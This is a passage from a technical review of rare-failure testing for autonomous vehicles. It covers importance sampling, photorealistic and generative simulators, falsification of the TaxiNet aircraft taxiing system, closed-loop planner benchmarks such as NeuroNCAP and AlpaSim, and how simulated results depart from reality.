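*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) sets a stricter standard. If the disturbances are normally distributed, q must account for every *dominating point*, which is roughly the most likely failure in its part of the failure region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to learn the failure region, builds q from its dominating points and derives bounds on the failure probability. The diffusion models described earlier also aim to cover several failure modes. All these methods learn from runs already simulated, so they can still miss a failure mode that never appears in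 those runs and doesn't affect their scores.

### Errors in the operating distribution

Even a perfect sampler computes the failure probability under p, and p is itself an estimate. Suppose the tester has recordings of 10,000 real encounters with pedestrians. If low sun and dark clothing coincide in 1 of 1,000 encounters, about ten recordings show both, so their joint frequency has a standard error of about 32 per cent, compared with 9 per cent from the 800 simulated runs. The recordings probably contain no encounter that also has a close step-out, so the tester must multiply separate frequencies and assume independence. If the two conditions are linked as in the previous section, so that the true probability triples, the reported value of 1 in 100,000 is wrong by far more than its stated error.

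If the tester later obtains better data on p, they can correct the estimate by reweighting the old runs, without new simulation. The same 100 collisions get the weight 0.00024 instead of 0.00008. The tester can also try several versions of p to see how much the result depends on it. Reweighting works as long as q drew enough of the conditions that the new p makes more likely.

Models of other road users are harder to correct. Feng and colleagues cite a rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles for average US drivers, so traffic recordings contain very little of what people do just before a crash. According to Liu and Feng, inaccurate models of driver behaviour can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. The recordings that O'Kelly and colleagues used show only human drivers, so they don't show how people respond to a self-driving car. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased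 because it agrees on average with their simulation of ordinary traffic, which is a weaker claim than agreement with real roads.

Sinha and colleagues warn that if p differs from real conditions, the result could be overconfidence in the tested system. Two years earlier, O'Kelly and colleagues had argued that their method can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when p is inaccurate. The two points are compatible because a collision found in simulation is worth investigating whatever its probability.

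## What photorealistic simulators make testable

No search or sampling method can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. Many of the simulators in the previous sections are *object-level*, meaning they give the driving software a list of nearby objects, with positions and speeds, instead of camera images. The software plans from this list, so the test doesn't cover the networks that would normally extract it from images.

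In the pedestrian example, the simulator cannot reproduce the one collision in the original table, because the list includes the pedestrian as soon as she steps out. The extra 0.4 s of delay comes from processing the camera image, a stage the simulator skips.

A tester can write the effect into the simulator, for instance by adding the pedestrian to the list 0.4 s late whenever the sun is low and the pedestrian is wearing dark clothing. Warner and colleagues similarly added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. But the tester must already know about the effect, so the search can only rediscover it. A *photorealistic simulator* produces sensor data close enough to real recordings to feed the system's own perception, so the tester can measure the delay.

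### The closed sensor loop

The rendering, planning, control and movement described in the section on cost form a loop, because each new image depends on where the last step left the car. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, compute the movement from the controller's steering angle δ and acceleration a. The car has position (x, y), heading θ and speed v, and L is the distance between its axles:

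dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / L, dv/dt = a

The time a network takes to detect a pedestrian depends on how the car drives, so a tester cannot measure it from a recording made at another speed. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 15 m away is 1,000 × 1.7 / 15 = 113 pixels tall. If the network detects her only once she is 160 pixels tall, the car must first come within 10.6 m of her. That takes 0.44 s at 10 m/s and 0.88 s at 5 m/s.

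Some failures arise only when one stage passes its output to the next. *Lao Siji* describes a case in which the simulator's controller received the planned path unchanged. The controller followed positions with no penalty on steering, so when the path demanded more deceleration than the brakes could deliver, it steered instead, and the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes.

Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found a related weakness, which is that some planned paths have middle points that imply impossible accelerations or turns. They smoothed the middle of each path and kept its end point. For the planner UniAD, this moved the paths 3 cm further from the human driver's on average, which would score slightly worse in an open-loop test. In closed loop, however, UniAD's score on 34 scenes rose from 27.8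 to 37.3 out of 100.

Benchmarks differ in how much of the loop they close. In the first version of the driving benchmark NAVSIM, the software plans once from recorded images, and a simulator carries out the plan for a few seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this open-loop evaluation because the software never receives an image that depends on its own driving.

### Game engines

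Simulators can produce images in three ways, and the choice determines what a search can vary. A game engine draws each image from hand-built three-dimensional models, with lights, weather and surfaces that the tester can set. CARLA does this for cars and X-Plane for aircraft. Every object is a separate model with its own settings, so a tester can change one thing without changing the rest.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) used this control to build 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing the road where the other has a pedestrian. Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the unfamiliar routes.

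In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models scored around 100 on the matching familiar routes and zero in this scenario. One of the four receives exact object positions instead of images, so the picture cannot fully explain the failures. These models also did badly when trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, which suggests that they had not learned to stop and wait.

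Game engines need a large and varied collection of 3D models, which takes a lot of manual work to build, and their output often still looks different from real footage (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026, *DecoupleGS*).

### Falsifying an aircraft taxiing system

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used X-Plane to find failures in TaxiNet, diagnose their causes and repair the system. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a hand-written controller steers based on these estimates. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

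The researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit that draws test conditions, runs the simulator and scores each run. They varied six parameters:

- the aircraft's starting position across the runway, up to 8 m from the centreline on either side;
- its starting position along the runway, up to 2,000 m;
- its starting angle, up to 30° from straight ahead;
- the type of cloud, with six options from clear to stormy;
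- the amount of rain;
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm.

Because most runs started away from the centreline, the researchers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 s and stay there until the run ended at 30 s. This requirement is an "always" nested inside an "eventually", so the scoring rules for signal temporal logic apply. An aircraft that reaches the line in time and then strays at most 0.9 m from it scores 1.5 − 0.9 = +0.6 m.

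Failures were so common that a guided search was unnecessary. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs with randomly drawn conditions, and left the runway entirely in 9.1 per cent. Finding the causes was harder, and the researchers started by plotting the scores against each parameter.

The plots showed that TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed when the aircraft started about 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway, where scores fell to around −30 m. A second runway crosses at about 1,450 m and interrupts the painted lines.

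It was harder to explain why, at two or three in the afternoon, the system did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, even though the clear-sky picture was bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

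This diagnosis depended on the game engine, because nobody can switch off shadows on a real runway. The failure could not have occurred in an object-level simulator, which would have supplied the aircraft's exact position at any time of day.

To find which component was at fault, the researchers also reran the failing cases with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every case passed, so the failures came from the network and not the controller.

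They then retrained the network on new images from X-Plane, keeping the number of training images the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| randomly drawn conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| conditions spread evenly over the ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| extra weight on the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

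Retraining on varied conditions removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Giving the crossing extra weight helped, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line at the crossing, and this version did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. If each test again used about 4,000 runs, 0.6 and 0.5 per cent correspond to about 24 and 20 runs, too small a difference to matter. The tests and the new training images came from the same simulator, so the table measures improvement inside X-Plane. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

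A guided search became useful after the first retraining. The cross-entropy method needed about 1,200 runs to concentrate on the remaining failures of the network trained on randomly drawn conditions. It ended up drawing 79 per cent of its starting points from between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway, up from 10 per cent at the outset. That is an efficient way to collect images of one known weakness, but it would have been a poor way to look for others, because only about 1 per cent of the draws fell outside the crossing area and the first 200 m.

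### Scenes reconstructed from recorded drives

The second way to make images is to fit a three-dimensional scene to footage from a real drive. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a neural network that gives a colour and a density for any point in space viewed from any direction. The simulator computes each pixel by adding up the colours along the line of sight, and training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting is fitted in the same way but uses coloured blobs instead of a network. Both methods let the simulator draw the street from positions the recording car never occupied.

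To move the other vehicles too, the simulator has to separate them from the background. Li, Ni and colleagues describe how this works with blobs. Each vehicle has its own coordinate system, and to place it in the street, the simulator rotates every blob's centre by the vehicle's heading R and shifts it by the vehicle's position t:

position in the street = R × position on the vehicle + t

A blob on a van's rear left corner might be 2 m behind the van's centre and 1 m to its left, at (−2, 1). Turning the van 90° to the left moves the blob to (−1, −2) relative to the centre. If the van's centre is at (30, 5) in the street, the blob ends up at (29, 3). The simulator also rotates the blob's shape and the way its colour changes with the viewing direction.

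Lighting is harder to change because the recorded colours already include the light at the time of recording. A van recorded at noon keeps its noon highlights when the simulator puts it in a street at dusk. Li, Ni and colleagues correct for this by matching the van's colours to the nearby background and drawing a shadow beneath it. This fits the van to the light in the recorded street, but it doesn't let a tester simulate a lower sun across the whole scene.

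The recording also restricts which vehicles a tester can use. If the cameras saw a van only from behind, the simulator has no data for its front. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) therefore log which of eight directions the cameras saw each vehicle from, and discard vehicles that a planned scenario would show from an unrecorded side.

### Planners that detect an obstacle and still hit it

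Ljungbergh and colleagues used a NeRF to test two driving systems, UniAD and VAD. Both are *end-to-end planners*, neural networks trained as a whole to turn camera images into a planned path. The test takes its name and scenario types from Euro NCAP.

The researchers chose 14 recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives. They removed all the moving road users and put one vehicle back on a collision course with the self-driving car, so that the two would collide after about four seconds if the car kept its speed and steering. The vehicle stood in the car's lane, approached head-on in that lane, or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times, with small random changes to the vehicle's position, angle and speed.

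A run without a collision earns 5 points. A collision earns

4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / reference speed)

where the reference speed is the impact speed if the car does nothing. The collision in the pedestrian example, at 5.3 m/s instead of 10, would earn 1.9 points.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. UniAD includes a correction step that shifts the planned path away from places where it expects other road users. The researchers also tested UniAD without this step, and added a similar step to VAD.

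| Driving software | Stationary | Head-on | From the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD as published | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| UniAD without correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| VAD as published | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 68.7 |

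The braking rule keeps the car at a constant speed, then brakes when the perception part of UniAD or VAD detects something in a 4 m wide strip ahead, less than two seconds' travel away (20 m at 10 m/s). The rule avoided the stationary vehicle in at least 90 per cent of runs, while VAD, using the same detections, hit it in 96 per cent. The rule was no better than UniAD overall, because it never avoided a moving vehicle. Braking cannot prevent a head-on collision, and a crossing vehicle probably entered the strip too late.

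Detection was mostly good. UniAD detected the vehicle at 5 to 25 m in 83 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. VAD did about as well, except that it detected only 64 per cent of vehicles approaching from the side at 15 to 25 m, partly because it covers only 15 m to each side. Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that the planning was at fault rather than the rendered images.

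Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, checked this for each collision of a newer planner, DiffusionDrive. The planner crashed in 29 per cent of episodes and had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of those crashes. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner found it at least half the time while it was between 5 and 35 m away. A vehicle found late could still meet this criterion, so the 95.9 per cent may include some crashes that began with slow detection, like the one in the pedestrian example.

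KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) gives a likely reason why planners fail to react. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network can predict the human driver's next few seconds well by assuming the car will keep its present speed. A network that learns this shortcut brakes too late when the car ahead slows down.

NeuroNCAP could not have tested the pedestrian example. Its scenarios leave out pedestrians because its renderer handles only rigid objects, and the renderer also cannot show rain accurately.

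### Generative world models

A *generative world model* is a video model that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It learns from large amounts of footage, so it can show things nobody recorded on the street being simulated.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes one such model, trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. It receives four inputs:

- one real image to start from;
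- a text that describes the weather, the light and the time of day;
- a simple drawing of the simulated scene, with lane markings as lines and road users as boxes;
- its own recent images, which keep the street consistent over time.

An ordinary simulator computes positions and draws them as boxes, and the model turns the drawing into realistic images. When the car brakes, the simulator moves the boxes accordingly in the next drawing. The four-camera version generates 16 images per camera at a time. That is about half a second of driving at 30 images per second, the rate of its training footage, so a braking command would affect the images only from the next batch on.

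In February 2026 the robotaxi operator Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, an adaptation of Google DeepMind's general world model Genie 3 that generates both camera images and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can change the car's own actions, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can also change the scene layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a change in words, such as snow, fog or nightfall.

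Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record in the same place. Waymo says that reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, and that its model avoids this problem. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so outsiders cannot yet check this claim.

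The three kinds of simulator give a tester different control over the conditions in the pedestrian example.

| | Game engine | Reconstruction | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | hand-built models | a recorded drive | a video model trained on many drives |
| Where the pedestrian steps out | any position | difficult, because she moves her limbs | any position, as a box in the scene layout |
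| Height of the sun | any number | as recorded | a description in words |
| Clothing | any available model | as recorded | a description in words |

Text prompts are the most flexible way to control a scene, but they are poorly suited to search. The Bayesian optimisation described earlier found the collision by changing the sun's direction in steps of 10° and comparing the scores. A prompt such as "low sun ahead" contains no angle to change in this way, and the model may place the sun differently each time. A game engine can show fewer kinds of scene, but the search can change its numerical settings gradually.

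### Closed-loop results in 2026

The UniAD and VAD results from NeuroNCAP are now dated, and much current testing of camera-based planners uses Nvidia's AlpaSim simulator. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim converts recorded drives into reusable scenes with two separate parts. A neural reconstruction supplies the camera images from the car's current position. A ground mesh and a map supply the geometry for detecting collisions, road departures and progress, so flaws in the images do not affect these measurements.

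A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from the recorded route. Otherwise the score depends on p, the car's progress as a share of the human driver's:

score = min(p / 0.8, 1)

A car that covers 60 per cent of the distance scores 0.75. This rule works for ranking planners but gives a search little guidance, because a car that misses a pedestrian by 10 cm scores the same as one that misses her by 10 m. A falsifier would have to compute its own robustness score from the simulator's geometry.

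NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) describes a public competition that Nvidia and two research partners opened in June 2026. Teams submit driving software, and the organisers run it on private scenes, which come from nine countries in the larger of the two tracks. In October the organisers corrected an error that had wrongly counted some cars as having left their corridor, and re-evaluated all earlier entries. Such an error would have especially affected an adaptive search for low scores, because the search would have kept returning to the scenes that triggered it.

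*Lao Siji*, the adapted openpilot model, came third on the larger track's private leaderboard. Its developers also ran several other planners on 433 AlpaSim scenes and on the splatting simulator HUGSIM. HUGSIM's score combines progress along the route with safety and comfort, and scores on both simulators run from 0 to 1.

| Planner | AlpaSim score | AlpaSim scenes scored zero | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
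| UniAD | 0.119 | 349 | 0.327 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 245 | 0.461 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 217 | 0.322 |
| openpilot, unadapted | 0.377 | 247 | 0.182 |
| py123d_garage, from KE:SAI | 0.774 | 63 | 0.457 |
| *Lao Siji* | 0.907 | 35 | 0.460 |

The last two planners lead on AlpaSim partly because their developers had trained them in other AlpaSim scenes. *Lao Siji* attributes the other planners' low scores as much to the unfamiliar simulator as to the planners themselves. On HUGSIM, where none of the planners had trained, WA-JEPA does as well as the two AlpaSim leaders, and none of the three reaches half the maximum score. DrivoR had the best open-loop score of the group on NAVSIM but fails half the scenes in AlpaSim.

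HUGSIM is harder partly because its traffic reacts to the car, and at the upper difficulty levels some vehicles try to cause a collision. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues won the HUGSIM challenge by smoothing the paths of a planner called VaVAM, which raised its score from 0.181 to 0.310. Their scenes differ from those in the table, so these scores are not comparable with the table's.

Simple braking rules still matter as much as they did in NeuroNCAP. *Lao Siji* steers with its trained network but limits its speed with a rule based on openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead. Without that rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 of the 433 scenes. Closed-loop training greatly reduced steering failures but left these front collisions at about 15. In 31 of the 35 collisions for which the human driver's timing was known, the car was ahead of where the human had been, typically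 by two seconds. Five or six of the front collisions in each test occurred in scenes with pedestrians near the car's path.

Researchers have also improved on the early NeuroNCAP results. Seyam and colleagues trained two planners on 50 additional dangerous scenes each. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent. Theocharous and colleagues used different training scenes and reduced SparseDrive's rate from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent. SparseDrive's starting rate on the same benchmark differs greatly between the studies, probably because they set up the test differently, so only the reductions within each study are informative.

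### Fixed test suites and adaptive search

NeuroNCAP, AlpaSim's challenge and *Fail2Drive* are test suites, which run every system on the same scenarios, fixed in advance, so that the results are comparable. A falsifier instead adapts its runs to the system it is testing.

| Suite | Images | Size | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | reconstruction | scenarios from 14 recordings, 100 runs each | one vehicle on a preset path |
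| AlpaSim, local test | reconstruction | 433 scenes of 20 s | repeat their recorded movements |
| HUGSIM | reconstruction | 436 scenes of up to 100 s | react, and some seek a collision |
| *Fail2Drive* | game engine | 200 routes of about 220 m | controlled by CARLA |

According to *LaWanle* (2026), HUGSIM advances in steps of 0.25 s and AlpaSim in steps of 0.1 s. Detection delays of 0.5 s and 0.9 s therefore differ by only one or two images in HUGSIM.

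The 100 runs per scenario in NeuroNCAP are random samples from a small region around a scenario that a person designed, rather than a search. A system that passes all of them could still fail just outside that region. The AlpaSim organisers keep their scenes private so that nobody can tune a system to them, but a falsifier needs scenes it can alter and as many runs as possible.

Test suites are also hard to build with a world model that reacts to the car. *WM-Cov* argues that testers cannot reason about such a model as they would about fixed scenarios, because what happens in a run depends on the planner as well as the prompt. It treats each completed run as the unit of evidence, and checks what the model generated before counting the run.

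O'Kelly and colleagues combined adaptive search with realistic images in 2018, using the cross-entropy method. More recently, Parashar and colleagues tested a robot arm in a photorealistic simulator and chose each new batch of tests based on the results so far. The most developed recent example in driving deliberately keeps the renderer out of the search.

Seyam and colleagues looked for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would make one particular planner crash. Their video generator takes about 1.4 GPU-hours to render a clip of 5.4 s, and each search would need about 60 clips. For 50 dangerous scenes they estimate roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. They avoided this cost in four steps:

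1. They copied the part of the planner that decides on the path, and trained a small network to feed it the positions of road users and lanes instead of images.
2. They adjusted the other vehicle's steering and acceleration to bring it into the path that the copied planner would take. A grid of 25 cells, sorted by the timing and the angle of the approach, kept the search from finding the same attack over and over.
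3. For each attack they computed an escape route that keeps 4 m clear of the attacker after a reaction time of one second, and discarded the 15 per cent of attacks that had none.
4. They rendered only the 50 scenes they had selected, and trained the real planner on them.

The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering another 70. The failures the search found were partly specific to each planner. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on scenes found for DiffusionDrive, but by only 6.7 points after training on scenes found for SparseDrive. A fixed suite gives both planners the same scenes, so it would probably miss some of these weaknesses.

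The method assumes that perception works, because the copied planner receives exact positions. The researchers justify this with their finding that about 96 per cent of collisions happened despite detection. But the search cannot find the remaining 4 per cent, or a collision with the pedestrian in dark clothing under a low sun, because its inputs include neither the sun nor her clothing.

Two other recent methods start from real drives and do not adapt to the planner's weaknesses. Theocharous and colleagues search reconstructed scenes for paths on which another vehicle would hit the recording car, and found one in 979 of 1,060 attempts. The search depends on the street's geometry, not on any planner's responses, so the same scenes can be used to test every planner. *X-World 1.6* (2026) uses a generative world model to replay the moments before a known failure, then lets the driving software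 continue in generated images. Developers can use it to check whether the failure recurs after they change the software, but only for failures they have already found.

Finding the pedestrian collision without knowing about it in advance requires rendering every run the search tries, as Fremont and colleagues did with TaxiNet.

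## Where photorealistic simulation departs from reality

Rendering every run helps only if the driving software responds to the images as it would to real ones. The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the same situation in reality. This difference can include *spurious failures*, which occur only in simulation, and *missed failures*, which are real failures that the simulation does not reproduce.

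Simulation can miss real failures of the braking car and also produce spurious ones. If the simulator draws the pedestrian's dark coat slightly too light, the network may detect her in low sun after 0.6 s instead of 0.9 s. The simulated car then stops 0.67 m short of her, though the real car would hit her. If the simulator instead smears the image along the edge of the van, detection may take 0.9 s on a clear day, and the simulated car hits her, though the real car would stop in time.

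### Why testers notice only one of the two errors

Engineers inspect simulated runs that fail, but they have no reason to replay runs that end safely. Suppose 10,000 runs produce 20 collisions, and replaying them shows that smeared images caused five. If one in 500 of the other 9,980 runs would have ended in a collision on a real road, the campaign missed about 20 failures, as many as it reported. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, testers would have to repeat about 1,500 of the safe runs with a real car.

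A guided search favors scenes with low scores, which makes both errors worse. Smeared images lower the score, so the search keeps returning to them. A coat rendered too light raises the score, which steers the search away from the real danger. Repairing the simulator after each spurious failure removes only the first kind of error.

A simulator can miss more failures than it finds. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target and a one-tenth-scale racing car that follows a curved line. One failure predictor, trained only on simulated runs, caught 11 per cent of the arm's failures and 36 per cent of the car's in 20 real runs per robot. The simulator did not model the limits of the arm's reach or how the car's tyres slip at speed.

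The researchers then did 20 real runs with the arm and 30 with the car, mostly in conditions that the simulation had marked as safe. A predictor trained on both simulated and real data caught 89 per cent of the arm's failures and 100 per cent of the car's. The samples are small and each problem had only two parameters, but real tests can uncover missed failures only if some of them cover cases that passed in simulation.

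### Four kinds of realism

A convincing picture covers only the first row of this table.

| Kind of realism | What has to match | How a mismatch could hide the pedestrian collision |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | the sensor data, as the driving software processes them | the coat looks too light |
| Vehicle physics | the car's response to braking and steering | the simulated brakes act at once |
| Behaviour | how other road users move and react | the simulated pedestrian always walks on and never stops in the lane |
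| Frequency | how often situations occur, alone and together | low sun and dark clothing almost never coincide |

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong et al., 2025) compared driving world models on 24 measures, and no model led on all of them. Models with detailed textures often broke the laws of physics, and models with stable geometry lacked realistic behaviour. Some good-looking videos cut the accuracy of object-detection and road-segmentation networks by 30 to 50 per cent. In almost all the generated worlds, planners collided or drifted off the road. The planners may be partly responsible, because the test used UniAD and VAD, which also crashed often in NeuroNCAP.

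Simplified vehicle physics can hide a collision when the stopping margin is small. In NeuroNCAP, Ljungbergh and colleagues used a vehicle model without delays, friction or suspension, on roads without potholes or gravel. If the real brakes of the car in the example need 0.2 s to build up force, the car travels 2 m further and hits the pedestrian in ordinary conditions, where the simulated car stops 1.67 m short.

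In *The Neverwhere Visual Parkour Benchmark Suite*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran one control program on a real four-legged robot and in simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. The robot completed 75 per cent of the hurdles course in both, but on stairs it completed 85 per cent in simulation and 60 per cent in reality. The researchers attribute the difference to the more complicated physics of real stairs, though with 20 trials per task some of it could be chance.

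Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so other road users often behave unrealistically. If the tested car brakes for a pedestrian where the recording car drove on, a van behind it repeats its recorded movement and can hit the braking car. A human driving the van would probably have avoided the collision. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls these "ghost" collisions and reports significantly fewer of them when its generated traffic reacts to the car. Replay can also hide a failure, because a replayed pedestrian never hesitates in response to an approaching car.

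Frequency is independent of the other three. NVIDIA released AlpaSim with roughly 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five hours of driving. Even if every image were perfect, five hours would contain very few rare situations, and their share of the set would be a poor estimate of how often they occur on the road.

### Reconstructions away from the recorded path

A reconstructed street contains only what the cameras recorded. If the recording car stayed in its lane and the tested car swerves 3 m to the left, the simulator has to fill in surfaces for which it has little or no data.

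Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that on the recorded route, three planners predicted paths about as accurately from Gaussian-splatting images as from real ones. The researchers expect the images to stay faithful only near that route, so they discarded every generated training drive that strayed too far from it. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with the four-legged robot, because the scenes were filmed with hand-held cameras and the footage does not cover the position of the robot's camera.

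NeuroNCAP's images also show artefacts when the car deviates far from the recording or comes very close to an object, and both happen just before a collision. The close-range artefacts matter less for braking, because the car in the example has to start braking at least 8.33 m from the pedestrian to stop in time, and artefacts that appear closer than that can change only the impact speed. They matter more if the car tries to steer around the pedestrian at the last moment.

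AlpaSim's 4 m limit on straying from the recorded route can turn this weakness into a spurious failure. A car that swerves that far to avoid the pedestrian scores zero even if it touches nobody, the same score as a car that hits her.

Because NeuroNCAP leaves out pedestrians and rain, its good match between real and rendered images, described below, does not extend to either.

### World models that drop or invent objects

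A generative world model can draw a street from any position, but it also has to keep track of the objects there. *MemoBench* (2026) tests this with 360 clips in which an object leaves the frame and should return. No model scored above 0.6 for bringing the object back. Some models scored well on consistency only because they barely moved the camera.

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026), the objects that do return scored only about 0.62 to 0.66 on whether their condition was what it should have been. The models did better with objects that had moved than with objects that had changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over.

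In a driving model such as OmniDreams, the box drawn for a pedestrian should make her reappear where the simulator has put her after she passes behind a van. But the box does not determine her clothing. If she disappears in a dark coat and returns in a light one, the vehicle's perception network may detect her sooner than it would in reality.

Errors can also build up over a run. *HelloWorld* (2026), which connects a world model to the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, describes this as a central difficulty of closed-loop use. The driving model acts on generated images, the world model continues from its own earlier output, and both move further from the recorded drive with every step. The training is designed to cope with this, but the published demonstrations are selected examples.

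Driving world models that can generate collisions appear to rarely invent them in ordinary driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested such models on routine drives from nuScenes, and none had a collision rate above 1 per cent.

Even a low rate of invented collisions may be too high for a falsifier. Suppose a world model invents a collision in 0.5 per cent of runs, and the tested car would really collide in 1 run in 100,000. In 100,000 simulated runs, the tester would get about 500 invented collisions and one real one. A search that favours collisions would find the invented ones first.

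Replaying a drive that is known to have succeeded can reveal spurious failures caused by the simulator. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) replayed the recorded human path in a world model for 90 difficult events, and the replay succeeded in all of them. By the rule of three, the world model could still cause failures in up to about 3 per cent of such events. The check also covers only the path that the human drove, where the recording gives the generated images the most support, and it cannot reveal real failures that the simulator misses.

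### Does a generator cover the long tail?

The recorded video used to train a model contains many examples of common situations and hardly any of rare ones. If a situation arises once in 100,000 hours, there is an 81 per cent chance that OmniDreams's 21,000 hours of footage contain no example of it, provided the footage is representative.

Recorded driving also leaves out most crashes, so a world model trained on it can suffer from *survivorship bias*, the error of learning only from cases that ended well. When a collision is close, the model may instead show the car ahead pulling away or the pedestrian stepping back. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* warns that leaving out the collision would make a dangerous driving decision look safe.

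The argument for generators is that they can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on many clips of dark coats and many of low sun may not need a clip that shows both. Developers can also widen the training data. Waymo's model, which can generate elephants and tornadoes, started from a general world model, and footage of real accidents can teach a model what a collision looks like.

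Low sun and dark clothing together delay detection of a pedestrian by far more than the sum of their separate effects, because the glare hides the coat. A generator that has learned each effect separately could produce a plausible image in which the coat remains visible. Nobody would notice the error without a real recording of the same combination, and such recordings are rare because the combination itself is rare.

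Image generators probably expand the range of situations testers can simulate much faster than the range in which anyone can confirm that the images are realistic. A generated elephant on the road is still a useful test, because a car that drives into it has a problem worth investigating. But if the car stops, the tester learns much less about how it would respond to a real elephant.

### Comparing real and rendered images

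The most direct way to measure the gap in appearance is to give the same software real and rendered images of the same drive, as Ljungbergh and colleagues did for the 14 recordings behind NeuroNCAP. The detection score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects the network finds with how accurately it describes them. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over three seconds.

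| Planner | Images | Detection score | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | real | 0.490 | 1.16 m |
| UniAD | rendered | 0.489 | 1.24 m |
| VAD | real | 0.449 | 1.01 m |
| VAD | rendered | 0.413 | 1.16 m |

UniAD detected objects equally well in real and simulated images, while VAD's detection score was 8 per cent lower in simulation. The researchers consider this acceptable, partly because most objects in the check were further away than the vehicles in their crash scenarios, and therefore harder to see. This is a reasonable defence of their main finding that the planners hit vehicles they had detected.

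Similar average scores on real and rendered images are weaker support for a search for rare perception failures. The images came from the recorded path, where reconstruction works best, and the scores exclude pedestrians. Equal averages can also hide different mistakes. If the network misses a cyclist only in the real images and a parked car only in the rendered ones, the scores may agree even though the simulator gives the wrong result for both scenes.

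### Repeating simulated runs on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated tests with tests of a real car. They built a digital copy of a test site in California from lidar scans and photographs, and ran the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5 in it. In the test scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The search varied when she started, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of her.

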